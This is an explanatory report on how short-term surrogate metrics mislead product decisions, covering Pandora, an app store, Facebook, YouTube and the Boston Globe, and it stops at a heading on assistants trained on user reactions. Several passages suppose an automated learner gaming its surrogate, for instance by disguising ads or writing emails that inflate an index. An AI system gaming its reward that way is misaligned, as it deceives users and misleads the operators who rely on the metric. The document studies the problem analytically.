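Pandora, an American internet radio service, ran a much longer experiment on the number of ads, from June 2014 to April 2016. It assigned listeners to nine groups, which combined three, four or six ad breaks an hour with one ad per break, two ads per break, or alternating breaks of one and two ads. Each group had 1% of listeners, and another 10% formed a control group with the usual schedule. Listeners stayed in the same group throughout. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed the results for almost 35 million people.

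Pandora did not always have a suitable ad to play, and it changed the schedule only in its phone apps. The groups therefore heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour on average, a narrower range than planned. Goli and colleagues accounted for this by using only the differences between groups caused by the random assignment.

By the final month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening time by about 2.1% and the number of days on which people listened by 1.9%. These effects grew for a year and mostly levelled off after 12 to 15 months. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at the beginning and 0.07% by the end. Goli and colleagues conclude that a test of a month or two could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

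People mostly responded by listening less often. About 18% of the decline in hours came from shorter listening on active days, 42% from fewer active days among people who still listened, and 40% from people who did not listen at all in the final month. A surrogate based on listening time per active day would have failed to capture most of the loss, however long Pandora waited.

Pandora's long-run figures do not show that more ads reduced revenue. The group with the most ads heard 38% more ads per hour than the control group and listened for 2.9% fewer hours, which works out to roughly 34% more ads per listener. Revenue could still have fallen if the extra ads sold for less, but Goli and colleagues had agreed with Pandora not to discuss what the results meant for the company's policy. The experiment is strong evidence that a short test gets the size of the effect wrong, but not that it gets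 wrong whether revenue rises or falls.

More ads also led some listeners to pay for the ad-free version. Each additional ad per hour raised the share of subscribers at the end of the experiment by 0.14 percentage points, when only about 1% of these listeners had subscribed at the start. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, a later Pandora study of more than seven million people, found that the effect on subscriptions levels off within six months, while the effect on listening takes more than a year. A company measuring at six months would see nearly all the extra subscriptions but only part of the lost listening, which would make extra ads look better than they are.

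Goli and colleagues tested whether Pandora could have avoided the experiment by studying its existing records. They applied several standard methods to data from the 18 million people in the control group and compared the results with those of the experiment.

| Method | Effect of one more ad per hour on listening time | Effect on active days |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | −2.1% | −1.9% |
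| Comparing listeners who heard more and fewer ads | −3.5% | −1.1% |
| The same, adjusting for age, postcode and earlier behaviour | −6.3% | −4.2% |
| Using differences in advertisers' demand across regions and age groups | −11.5% | −8.9% |

The more sophisticated methods gave worse answers. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad. Someone who listens all day uses up the ads available to them and then hears fewer per hour, so heavy listening causes a low ad load. In a naive analysis, this looks like evidence that a low ad load causes heavy listening.

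The experiment showed that more ads increase the number of subscribers, whereas the records suggested that they reduce it. The false result was plausible, because people who enjoy the free service less might never grow attached enough to pay. The kind of confounding that distorted the records can also distort a surrogate index that a company fits across users.

### An app store with up to six ads

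An experiment on an Android app store showed the problems seen at both Bing and Pandora. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, studied a store in an Asian country that had always put one sponsored app above its ordinary search results. For 66 days from September 2023, the store randomly assigned just over five million people to groups that saw between one and six sponsored apps. Advertisers paid whenever someone installed their app.

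| | One ad | Six ads | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue per user (scaled for confidentiality) | 35.72 | 51.18 | +43% |
| Apps installed through search, per user | 3.19 | 3.03 | −5% |
| Share of users who searched on an average day | 4.95% | 4.84% | −2.2% |
| Searches per user | 5.14 | 5.31 | +3.3% |

Fewer people searched on a given day, but the total number of searches rose, which works out to about 5.7% more searches per active user per day. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan think people searched again because the app they wanted was no longer near the top, and they note the similarity to Bing. A company that used the number of searches as its surrogate would have taken the increase as a sign that people liked the new layout.

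With four or more ads, the share of people searching also declined slightly as the experiment went on. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to adjust fully, so a 66-day experiment may understate the loss, though people use an app store very differently from a radio service.

Showing more ads did not always raise revenue, even in the short run. For the third of queries with the least successful ads, additional slots generally added no revenue, and three or four ads earned less than one ad did. For the third with the most successful ads, revenue rose with every slot. Installs fell in both groups as ads were added. Because revenue responded differently across queries, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan let an algorithm choose the number of ads for each one.

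### When an algorithm sets the ads

In most of the experiments described so far, the problem is delay. The company tested a change chosen in advance and would have misjudged it by looking too early. A company that has run some long tests can correct for this. If the effect of ads on listening always ended up three times as large as it was after one month, Pandora could multiply its one-month results by three. Google's quality model makes a similar but more detailed correction.

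Direct optimization is harder to correct for, because the correction is based on the kinds of changes made in the long tests. A learner that could redesign Google's results page, and was rewarded for higher predicted long-term revenue, might make the ads harder to distinguish from ordinary results. Clicks would rise, and because the ads would be as relevant as before, a model based on ad quality could predict little or no loss. But people who felt tricked might stop trusting the page. Google left interface changes out of its model because it could not predict their effects well, so a learner free to make them would be relying on the model where its predictions have the least support.

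The fault in Bing shows that such changes exist. No team would have proposed it, but it raised revenue by far more than most deliberate improvements do. A learner that could alter the ranking and received credit for revenue would have been rewarded for finding it. Kohavi and colleagues make the same point about people when they write that Bing would intentionally make its results worse if short-term measurements matched the company's goals. But no learner was involved, so the episode is evidence of the incentive and doesn't show what a learner would have done.

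Google put its research into an automated system in 2011, when it changed the function that chooses and orders ads to account for the long-term effect of showing an ad. The new function gives more weight to people's satisfaction after they click. Google used long-term studies both to motivate this change and to evaluate it, so it checked the surrogate again after the system had begun to act on it. The system could only choose and order ads, which ruled out many ways of raising the score. Advertisers could still adapt to the new rule, and Hohnhold and colleagues acknowledge that experiments that randomize users are not suited to measuring how advertisers react.

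The app store's algorithm optimizes a surrogate more openly. For each query, it estimates from recent results how many installs and how much revenue each number of ads produces. It then picks the number with the highest value of

$$\text{installs} + 0.01 \times \text{revenue}.$$

The store used this rule for 90% of its users over 22 days and kept the other 10% in groups with a fixed number of ads. The rule earned about as much revenue as always showing five ads, with 3% more installs. Compared with always showing one ad, it raised revenue by more than a third and reduced installs by about 1%. Its advantage did not shrink during the 22 days.

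This learner had little room to exploit errors on untested options, because it could show only one to six ads and the fixed groups supplied current evidence about each number. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan also argue that fixed rules go out of date, because three ads scored best in the earlier experiment and five scored best during the deployment. That comparison is weak, since the scores for three to six ads during the deployment were too close to tell apart.

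The greater risk is that the score counts installs and revenue but not whether people come back, even though fewer people searched in the earlier experiment when they saw more ads. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan chose installs as their measure of satisfaction partly because the store can observe them immediately after each search. If the loss of users grows over a year, as it did at Pandora, an algorithm that uses only recent installs and revenue will keep showing too many ads, and a 22-day test will not reveal the problem.

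## Facebook and YouTube: ranking and notifications judged by engagement

The app store's algorithm chose the number of ads with the highest weighted sum of installs and revenue. Facebook and YouTube rank posts and videos by a similar sum, mostly of predicted engagement such as clicks, comments and watch time. People with feeds ranked this way spend more time on the service than people with chronological feeds, even after months. Yet several changes that initially reduced engagement later increased it.

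### How a feed orders its posts

For each post that a person could see, statistical models predict how likely that person is to click on it, comment on it or share it. The feed multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. For person $u$ and post $i$,

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_k w_k\,p_k(u,i) + w_q\,q(i),$$

where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ (or the predicted watch time) and $w_k$ is its weight. The last term is a quality score, which is the same for every viewer. It might come from paid raters, or from a model trained to recognize clickbait. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop of 18 specialists, most of them from large platforms. They say the full formula often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

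Each time someone opens the app, the feed ranks every available post by this score and shows only the top few. As in best-of-$n$ selection, the errors that matter are those among the top-scoring posts.

Platforms would like to set the weights that maximize long-term retention, but the workshop participants had no agreed way to find them. Experiments can test only a small part of the possible combinations of weights, and estimates from user records have the free-time problem. The participants shared a rule of thumb that actions requiring more effort are more valuable for retention, so a long comment counts for more than a short one, and an emoji reaction for more than a like.

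### Engagement ranking against chronological feeds

The best evidence for engagement ranking comes from experiments that took it away. Several platforms told the workshop that they keep a random group of users on a roughly chronological feed, and that these users spend much less time on the service and are less likely to stay. Cunningham and colleagues also collected the public results:

| Experiment | Duration | Result with a roughly chronological feed |
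|---|---|---|
| Facebook, internal document of 2018 | 10 days | 3% less time spent, and still falling |
| Facebook, academic study of 2020 | 3 months | 20% less time spent |
| Instagram, same study | 3 months | 10% less time spent |
| Twitter, research paper of 2022 | Group kept since 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

These are large effects by the standards of online experiments. None of the public figures measure retention itself, though, so the claim about retention depends on what the platforms' employees said at the workshop. The ranking of the ordinary feeds in these comparisons also included quality terms. In the 2020 study, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 70% higher on Facebook's chronological feed than on its ordinary one, probably in part because the ordinary ranking demoted such sources.

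The experiments therefore compare a complete ranking system with almost no ranking. They are good evidence that predicted engagement is a useful surrogate, but they don't show whether a company that already ranks this way would gain by weighting engagement even more heavily. The experiments that do bear on that question changed only the quality terms.

### Removing and adding quality terms

In an experiment it called the minimal integrity holdout, Facebook gave a random group of people a feed with fewer quality terms. Dropping the terms aimed at clickbait and at "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to carry ads, had the largest effect. After one month, the group was more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (posts shown), but after two years it was less active. Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month result from a 2019 internal document and the two-year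 result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They don't give the size of the later decline.

Motyl and Ellingson (2024), in *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners*, describe similar experiments at Meta, Facebook's parent company, in which researchers withheld protections against harmful content for at least two years. Many unprotected users became less active or quit, while those with the strongest protections became more active. The article gives no figures and argues against cuts to safety staff. It may also describe the same holdout, so it adds little independent support.

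YouTube instead tried adding a quality term. In 2015 the company noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's homepages and ranked them lower. According to Cunningham and colleagues, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdout group. Their source is a quote from Cristos Goodrow, the executive in charge of recommendations, in a book by the investor John Doerr. In a post on YouTube's blog, Goodrow reports a 0.5% gain over two and a half months and doesn't mention an earlier drop. The two accounts are compatible if watch time first fell by 0.5% and then rose to 0.5% above the holdout group, but both come from Goodrow and neither includes the data.

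Facebook found the same pattern with notifications. In an experiment that ran for more than a year, it filtered them so that people received only the relevant ones. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. Sigerson and colleagues cite a post by the company's analytics team for this result and do not report the size of either effect.

Clicks are a poor guide to which notifications to send. Meta (2022) describes an Instagram model that picked recipients for a daily digest of stories by how likely they were to click. The click rate rose, but many digests went to very active people who would have seen the stories anyway. Suppose an active user clicks on 40% of digests and would have seen the stories 38% of the time without one, while an occasional user clicks on 10% and would have seen them 3% of the time. The digest raises the chance of seeing the stories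 by two percentage points for the active user and seven for the occasional one, but a model that ranks users by how likely they are to click sends it to the active user first. Meta also had to consider the opposite risk, that active people were active partly because of the notifications.

### Why reversals cluster around quality

The specialists whom Sigerson and colleagues gathered said reversals were rare, except in content quality, heavily monetized games and pricing. Content quality covers the Facebook and YouTube cases and Bing's deliberately worse search results. In pricing, Airbnb found that a short test can show an effect with the wrong sign because of "lead-day bias". The lead day is the number of days left before the night of a stay. A short test covers only part of the period in which a host can sell that night, so a strategy of starting with a high price and cutting it later may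 look worse than it is.

Part of the explanation for quality is that ranking posts by predicted engagement already maximizes predicted engagement, so adding a quality term that changes the order must lower it. If the term improves the long-term outcome, the surrogate and that outcome will move in opposite directions from the start.

The benefit takes time because people have to notice that the feed has improved and come back more often. Suppose a quality term costs $a$ percent of activity immediately and eventually adds $b$ percent as people adjust:

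$$\Delta(t) = -a + b\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right).$$

With $a = 0.4$, $b = 0.6$ and $\tau$ of six months, activity is down 0.31% after one month, breaks even after about six and a half months, and is up 0.19% after two years. If $b$ were only 0.3, activity would be down 0.35% after one month and would never break even. It would be very hard to tell a good quality term from a bad one with a one-month test, since the two results differ by 0.04 percentage points. Most product improvements don't have this problem because their immediate and delayed effects have the same sign.

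A small weight on quality should also lose less engagement for each improvement in quality than a large one, because it reorders only posts that nearly tie on engagement. As the weight grows, it starts to displace posts that people would have engaged with much more. This is consistent with engagement being a useful surrogate for improving on a chronological feed but a misleading one near its own maximum.

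The argument holds only if quality and engagement conflict, and many of the workshop's participants said they had found negative correlations between the two. Facebook's internal analyses suggest that the conflict is greatest among the posts with the widest reach. People rated more of the top 1% to 2% "bad for the world" and fewer "good for the world" than average. In 2019 the company found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly reposted copied material that had already drawn a lot of engagement.

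Such correlations can mislead. A feed that rewards both engagement and quality will show a poor post only if its predicted engagement is high, so the two will be negatively correlated among the posts people see even if they are unrelated among all posts. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this problem, though participants felt they had enough other evidence. Goodrow disagrees about YouTube, saying the company has seen no evidence that "borderline" videos, those that nearly break its rules, are more engaging on average. Flat-earth videos, for instance, get far fewer views than videos that say the Earth is round. Even if that is true on average, a few borderline videos could still score very highly, and a recommender would show those.

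Reversals may also seem more common with quality changes because companies look for them there. A team that believes a quality term will help in a year has a reason to run the test that long, whereas a team whose change lowers engagement for no obvious reason will usually stop the test.

### YouTube replaces clicks with watch time

Until 2012, YouTube recommended videos largely by how many clicks they got. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, since a click counted even if the viewer left after a few seconds. The "Reply Girls", a group of video makers covered by WNYC Studios, had learned to game these recommendations. In March 2012, YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) announced that time watched would become the leading indicator, though clicks would still count.

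When YouTube's recommender began optimizing watch time, views fell by about 20%, in a single day according to Business Insider. This would have looked like a disaster if YouTube had still judged itself by views. Meyerson, the company's head of creator communications, says in *YouTube Now*, a post for video makers, that watch time rose immediately and kept rising. That rise shows that the recommender increased what it was optimizing, but not that watch time was a better surrogate. Cunningham and colleagues credit the change with a long-term increase in retention and cite Goodrow's blog post, which reports the fall in views but gives no retention figure.

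Video makers began adapting almost at once. Some told YouTube they had shortened their videos so viewers would watch a larger share of each one. Others had made theirs longer to collect more minutes. Meyerson warned that both tactics could backfire, because the system counted how much a video added to the whole viewing session, including what the viewer watched next.

In 2013, the company committed further to watch time by setting a goal of one billion hours a day by the end of 2016. At a trial in California in February 2026, a senior YouTube executive defended the metric as a measure of value to users rather than addiction (Dinzeo, 2026, *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial*).

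By then YouTube had revised the surrogate again. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that YouTube was working on a measure called "quality watch time" but had not yet decided how it would work. Goodrow later described "valued watchtime", which counts only time spent on videos that viewers rate four or five stars in a survey. Few viewers answer the survey, so a model predicts the other ratings, and YouTube checks its predictions against real answers kept out of the training data. Even if the model predicts survey answers accurately, this check can't show that people who are recommended highly rated videos stay longer.

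### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook already counted reactions, comments and shares when ranking posts in its News Feed. In January, Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would also predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends, and favour those posts. He warned publishers that they might lose traffic if their posts rarely drew comments. Facebook expected some manipulation, and said it would keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting.

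Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave well-being as the reason. Research suggested that talking with friends was better for people than passively watching videos, and he expected time spent to fall. Internal documents show a second reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on them, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Comments and reshares were thus a surrogate for two long-term outcomes, well-being and retention.

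Facebook measured success with a points system. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment or reshare thirty, with adjustments for how close the people were. Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a significant comment. Its expected score is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 points. An article that starts arguments might have a 2% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a significant comment, for an expected score of 0.02 + 1.2 = 1.22 points. A feed that maximizes points would rank the article first, even though the photo is ten times as likely to get a like.

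In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. The surrogate apparently worked for retention, at least over those months. But in Facebook's repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

Publishers had meanwhile noticed that the new ranking favored divisive posts. Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that autumn that such posts were spreading while BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on self-care or animals struggled. One post about things that white people are guilty of saying drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the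 first half of the year, but Facebook's own researchers heard much the same from political parties. In April 2019 they reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative.

Publishers and parties now had a reason to draw comments by any means, which made a comment weaker evidence of a good conversation.

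Facebook's controlled comparisons would have missed most of this. In a 2018 test, the new ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between people on the new ranking and a group kept on the old one for six months. Both groups read posts by the same publishers, who had adapted to the ranking most people had. If those posts had become angrier, both feeds would have got worse, and the comparison could still have favoured the new ranking.

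Facebook's weights for emoji reactions had a simpler fault. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing documents obtained by *The Washington Post*, reports that the feed counted a reaction, including the angry face, as five likes because Facebook reasoned that reactions took more effort and showed stronger feeling. But people also used the angry face on posts they disliked, which pushed those posts up the feed. Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. According to The Hill, Facebook dropped a proposal to cut the weight of reactions that year, then reduced it to one and a half likes in 2020. It later set the weight of the angry face to zero. People then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity did not change, according to one internal document.

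Correcting the feed was difficult partly because some scores were enormous. Facebook could demote a suspect post by halving its score, but a few posts scored as high as a billion and stayed at the top even after their scores were halved.

Facebook also judged proposed corrections by the surrogate they were meant to correct. In the spring of 2020, after tests showed that the change reduced false content, it stopped boosting civic and health posts for the comments and shares they were likely to collect further down a chain of reshares. When Anna Stepanov's team proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it if it substantially reduced meaningful social interactions, according to a memo by Stepanov, who led the team responsible. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political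 posts.

Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, told the *Journal* that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that a team worked on limiting the damage. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, accused the newspaper's series of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of quoting selectively from leaked material. He wrote that some ideas from researchers have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. He replied in general terms and didn't dispute the specific claims about the 2018 ranking.

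No published evidence shows that the 2018 change eventually reduced retention, so it isn't an established case of the surrogate paradox for that outcome. The evidence that producers adapted is stronger, because it comes from several countries and from Facebook's own staff, but how much they changed is less certain. About 14 months after the change, the tracking company NewsWhip found divisive topics and angry reactions dominating many pages, but Nieman Lab cautioned that such content might have risen regardless of the algorithm.

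### A simulation in which only the content changes

A simulation can keep the ranking method fixed while producers adapt to it, which Facebook could not do. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rank documents competing to answer each query. The documents came from six domains and included web pages, news articles and product descriptions. A statistical model then identified the five measurable features, from a list including length and number of statistics, that best distinguished the top tenth. A second language model rewrote about 29% of the other documents to give them more typical values of those features. The cycle ran for 20 rounds, and a third language model scored the documents' quality at intervals.

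At the start, documents that were closer to the winning features also tended to be slightly better. This correlation weakened in all six domains, by 0.068 on average. For web pages it fell from 0.20 to 0.10. To check that rewriting alone was not responsible, the researchers repeated the simulation in three domains with randomly chosen features as the target:

| Domain | Change in correlation, winning features | Change in correlation, random features |
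|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

The correlation fell further when documents were optimized for the ranking, although the control used only three runs per domain and the correlations were weak to begin with. Average quality barely changed in several domains and rose in retail. So the features that earned a high rank became less predictive of quality, even though the documents generally didn't get worse.

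The simulation's rules probably explain some of that stability. The rewriting model had instructions to preserve factual claims and invent nothing, and 93% of the rewrites that Gao, Su and colleagues audited passed every check. The model could change how a document presented its subject, but it could not choose a different subject, as BuzzFeed and the Polish party could.

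## The Boston Globe: discounts targeted by a surrogate index

*The Boston Globe* used a surrogate index to decide which digital subscribers to offer a discount. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) describe the experiments they ran with the newspaper. They trained a policy directly on the index and, after 18 months of real revenue had come in, compared that policy with one trained on the revenue.

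### Choosing whom to offer a discount

Subscribers normally paid $6.93 a week. The first discount lowered the price to $4.99 for eight weeks, so the newspaper lost $15.52 on anyone who would have stayed without it. It made money on the discount only if the offer kept people subscribed for at least two and a quarter extra weeks on average. Such offers can also make customers more likely to leave, as unprompted offers did in a field experiment at a telecommunications company that Yang and colleagues cite.

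The newspaper wanted to maximize revenue over three years. Short-run revenue, the obvious autosurrogate, was a poor guide because a discount lowers subscribers' bills immediately, while any gain from longer subscriptions comes later. But if the newspaper had waited three years to learn which subscribers to offer a discount, the results would have come too late for its next few campaigns.

### From a randomized discount to a policy

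In August 2018, Yang and colleagues gave the discount to 806 of about 45,000 subscribers. They chose recipients at random, but subscribers with a higher predicted risk of cancelling were more likely to be chosen. Every subscriber had some chance of getting the discount. The highest chance was 50%, but for more than 80% of subscribers it was below 2%.

For the next six months they recorded each person's payments and the number of articles they read in each of the website's 20 most visited sections. Payments show whether someone has already left, and people subscribe mainly to read. The discount ended after two months, so the data also covered how people reacted when the full price returned.

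The researchers then fitted a surrogate index for three-year revenue to records from 2015 to 2018. They used it to predict the missing revenue for each subscriber $i$ in the experiment, giving an imputed revenue $\tilde Y_i$.

This shows how a person responded to the offer they received, but to evaluate a policy the newspaper also needs to know how similar people would respond to the alternative. Yang and colleagues therefore fitted a second model, $\hat m(x,a)$, which predicts imputed revenue from a subscriber's characteristics $x$ and the offer $a$. They corrected its predictions with the experiment's results:

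$$\hat\gamma_a(x_i) = \hat m(x_i,a) + \frac{\mathbf 1\{a_i=a\}}{p(a\mid x_i)}\left(\tilde Y_i-\hat m(x_i,a)\right).$$

Here $p(a\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the experiment gave this subscriber offer $a$, and the correction applies only to people who received that offer. Suppose one type of subscriber had a 10% chance of getting the discount. The model predicts revenue of $600 for them with the discount, but those who get it have an imputed revenue of $620. Each recipient's score is then 600 + 20/0.1 = $800, and everyone else's is $600. One in ten gets the discount, so the average score is $620, which is correct even though the model's prediction was wrong.

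Statisticians call this estimate doubly robust because, in large samples, it is right on average if either the model or the probabilities are right. The researchers knew the probabilities because they had set them. But dividing by a small probability makes the estimate noisy. For a subscriber with a 1% chance of the discount, a $20 error in the model's prediction changes the score by $2,000.

The estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is the average score of the offers it would make:

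$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat\gamma_{\pi(x_i)}(x_i).$$

Yang and colleagues looked for a high-value policy by training a classifier to choose the higher-scoring offer for each person. The penalty for each mistake was the difference between the scores. They trained the classifier on 80% of the subscribers and estimated the resulting policy's value on the rest.

The resulting policy would give the discount to 21% of subscribers. It selects recent subscribers more often than long-standing ones, and moderate readers of sports articles more often than very light or heavy ones. It also selects many people at high risk of cancelling, but it selects some at very low risk even more often. Offering discounts only to the people most likely to cancel would have missed these low-risk subscribers.

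### When the best policy on the index is best for revenue

Yang and colleagues prove that every policy has the same average value on the index as on the long-term outcome if three conditions hold. The experiment must randomize the offers and give every kind of subscriber some chance of each. Discounts must affect three-year revenue only through the six months of payments and reading, which is the surrogacy assumption. Comparability must also hold. The policy that is best on the index is then also best for revenue.

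The researchers doubt that these conditions ever hold exactly, but choosing a policy requires less. Let $\tau_{aa'}(x)$ be the average difference in long-term revenue between offers $a$ and $a'$ for subscribers with characteristics $x$, and let $\tilde\tau_{aa'}(x)$ be the same difference on the index. The best policy on the index is still best for revenue if

$$\operatorname{sign}\tilde\tau_{aa'}(x) = \operatorname{sign}\tau_{aa'}(x)$$

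for every pair of offers and every kind of subscriber. This condition is called sign preservation. The newspaper loses money only on people for whom the index favours the wrong offer, and the loss for each is the true difference between the two offers.

Suppose half of subscribers are new and half are long-standing, and the newspaper can offer a small or a large discount. The table gives invented effects of each discount on three-year revenue, compared with no discount.

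| | New: true effect | New: effect on index | Long-standing: true effect | Long-standing: effect on index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small discount** | +$60 | +$25 | +$20 | +$40 |
| **Large discount** | +$40 | +$45 | −$10 | −$30 |

When the newspaper has only one discount to offer, the index leads it to the best policy, whether that discount is the large one, which should go only to new subscribers, or the small one, which should go to everyone. The index is off by up to $35, so the $2e$ bound would allow for a loss, but these errors don't change whether any group should be offered the discount.

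With both discounts available, the newspaper would give new subscribers the large one because it scores higher on the index (45 against 25), even though the small one would earn $20 more. The index gives the right sign when either discount is compared with no discount, but the wrong sign when the two discounts are compared with each other. Yang and colleagues define sign preservation over every pair of offers, so their condition rules this case out.

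A budget causes a different problem, which sign preservation does not rule out. Suppose the newspaper offers only the small discount and can afford to give it to half of its subscribers. The discount raises the index more for long-standing subscribers, so they get it, and revenue rises by an average of $10 across all subscribers. Giving it to new subscribers would have raised revenue by $30, and choosing recipients at random by $20. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) construct a similar example in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*. Under a budget, the index also has to rank people correctly by how much they benefit. According to *The Amenability Framework* by Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025), effects on a surrogate can rank people correctly if they depend on the same underlying trait as the long-term effects, and in a similar way. One such trait might be how easily an offer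 persuades someone.

Xu and colleagues measured the loss from ranking errors in advertising experiments with 25 million users, where the long-term outcome was a purchase. They chose which users to show ads to by the estimated effect on a short-term measure, such as visits to the advertiser's site. This always did better than choosing at random. They describe the losses relative to targeting purchases directly as small, but their figures imply losses of 17% to 32% of the attainable gain when the advertiser could reach 5% of users, and 7% to 15% when it could reach 20%. The *Globe* avoided this problem because it had essentially no limit on how many people it could offer a discount.

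### The estimated gains

According to the index, the policy from the first experiment would add $40 per subscriber over three years compared with offering no discounts (95% interval $10 to $75). Only 21% of subscribers would get the discount, so a discount of $15.52 would add about $190 per recipient, or half a year of payments at full price.

In July 2019, the researchers ran a second experiment with about 95,000 subscribers and six offers: a thank-you email, a $20 gift card and four price cuts of different sizes and lengths. They used the first policy to decide who would get an offer, but kept some randomness. They refitted it on many random resamples of the data and based each person's chance of an offer on how many of the refitted policies recommended one. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Dean Eckles, Jeremy Yang* (2020), Eckles recommends continuing to experiment because a surrogate can stop predicting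 the long-term outcome.

Offers went to 5,688 people. Five of the six offers were new, so the first policy could not help choose among them, and the researchers assigned them at random with equal probability. The two smallest price cuts, to $5.99 for four or eight weeks, reduced cancellations most. A new policy trained on these results would give nothing to about a quarter of subscribers, the email to another quarter, and one of those two price cuts to nearly everyone else. Its estimated gain is $30 per subscriber over three years (95% interval $12 to $50).

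Yang and colleagues put the combined gain from the two experiments at $4–5 million. This is a projection, estimated with the index, of what the newspaper would have earned if it had applied each policy to everyone in the corresponding experiment, although their abstract describes it as an impact the approach "had". Only about 6% of the subscribers in the second experiment actually received an offer.

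### The comparison with observed revenue

By February 2020, the researchers had 18 months of real revenue from the first experiment. They trained one policy on this revenue and another on 18-month revenue imputed from the first six months, then used the real revenue to estimate the value of both. The policy trained on imputed revenue was worth an estimated $8 less per subscriber than the other, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies made the same choice for 72% of subscribers.

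Policies based on the index clearly beat offering no discounts when the index was built from two or more months of data, but not when it was built from only the first month, probably because the discount had not yet ended. Policies trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months never clearly beat offering no discounts. This suggests that the index was more useful than short-run revenue, although the paper compares each kind of policy only with offering no discounts, not with the other kind.

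Yang and colleagues conclude that the policies based on imputed and real revenue are statistically indistinguishable, and say they can rule out large losses from using the index. Sigerson and colleagues, including Eckles, an author of both papers, later noted that the comparison had low statistical power. The interval implies a standard error of about $7.40, so by the standard formula, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a loss only if it was at least $21 per subscriber.

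The main reason is that so few people received the discount. The evaluation used a fifth of the data, which would have included about 160 of the 806 recipients. Only subscribers for whom the policies disagree provide evidence about the difference between them, and if recipients were spread evenly, about 45 were in that group. Before the first experiment, the researchers suspected that it might be too small. In their simulations, they could reliably detect even the discount's average effect on recipients only if it cut cancellations by more than 20%.

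The policy trained on real revenue is also an imperfect benchmark, since the researchers learned it from the same noisy data. *Doing More with Less*, a marketing paper, shows that targeting on the actual long-term outcome can fail because unexplained differences between customers accumulate over time, and that a surrogate index can do better. So a policy could match the one trained on real revenue and still fall well short of the best possible policy. However, the comparison doesn't count the benefit of acting a year earlier, which the index makes possible for the newspaper.

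The check covers one discount over 18 months. It did not test the three-year predictions or the choice among six offers.

### A fixed menu of randomized offers

Conditions at the *Globe* were favourable for a surrogate. The learner could choose who got which offer, but it could not invent an offer, redesign the website or send reminders to read. The researchers had randomized every available offer, so they had at least some evidence about each choice the learner could make. The index also included six months of actual payments, which are part of the long-term outcome.

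Yang and colleagues explain how a different kind of intervention could have made the index inaccurate. Suppose only very dedicated subscribers normally read certain sections of the newspaper. If an intervention gets less dedicated people to read them too, the index will overestimate the revenue they will bring in. A price cut is unlikely to do this, but a learner that wrote its own emails could raise the index just by linking to articles in those sections. The researchers caution that their results may not carry over to other settings, especially ones with very different actions.

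A policy with only a few options can still choose badly. In a simulation in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026), a policy chose among five messages using a surrogate that had a correlation of 0.77 with the outcome across users. The surrogate overrated the worst messages most, so the policy settled on the worst one and did 50% worse than random choice. With so few messages, a company can check for this problem by comparing each message's average surrogate score with its average outcome, but the result may be unclear. When Lee and colleagues did this for five messages in a real notification system, the correlation between the averages was −0.80, with an interval too wide to establish that the relation was negative.

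A system that generates its own content can produce far more outputs than any experiment could randomize. Training may lead it to produce kinds of output that no earlier experiment included, and the developer would have no randomized results for checking the surrogate's errors on them.

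## ChatGPT and Cursor: assistants trained on user reactions

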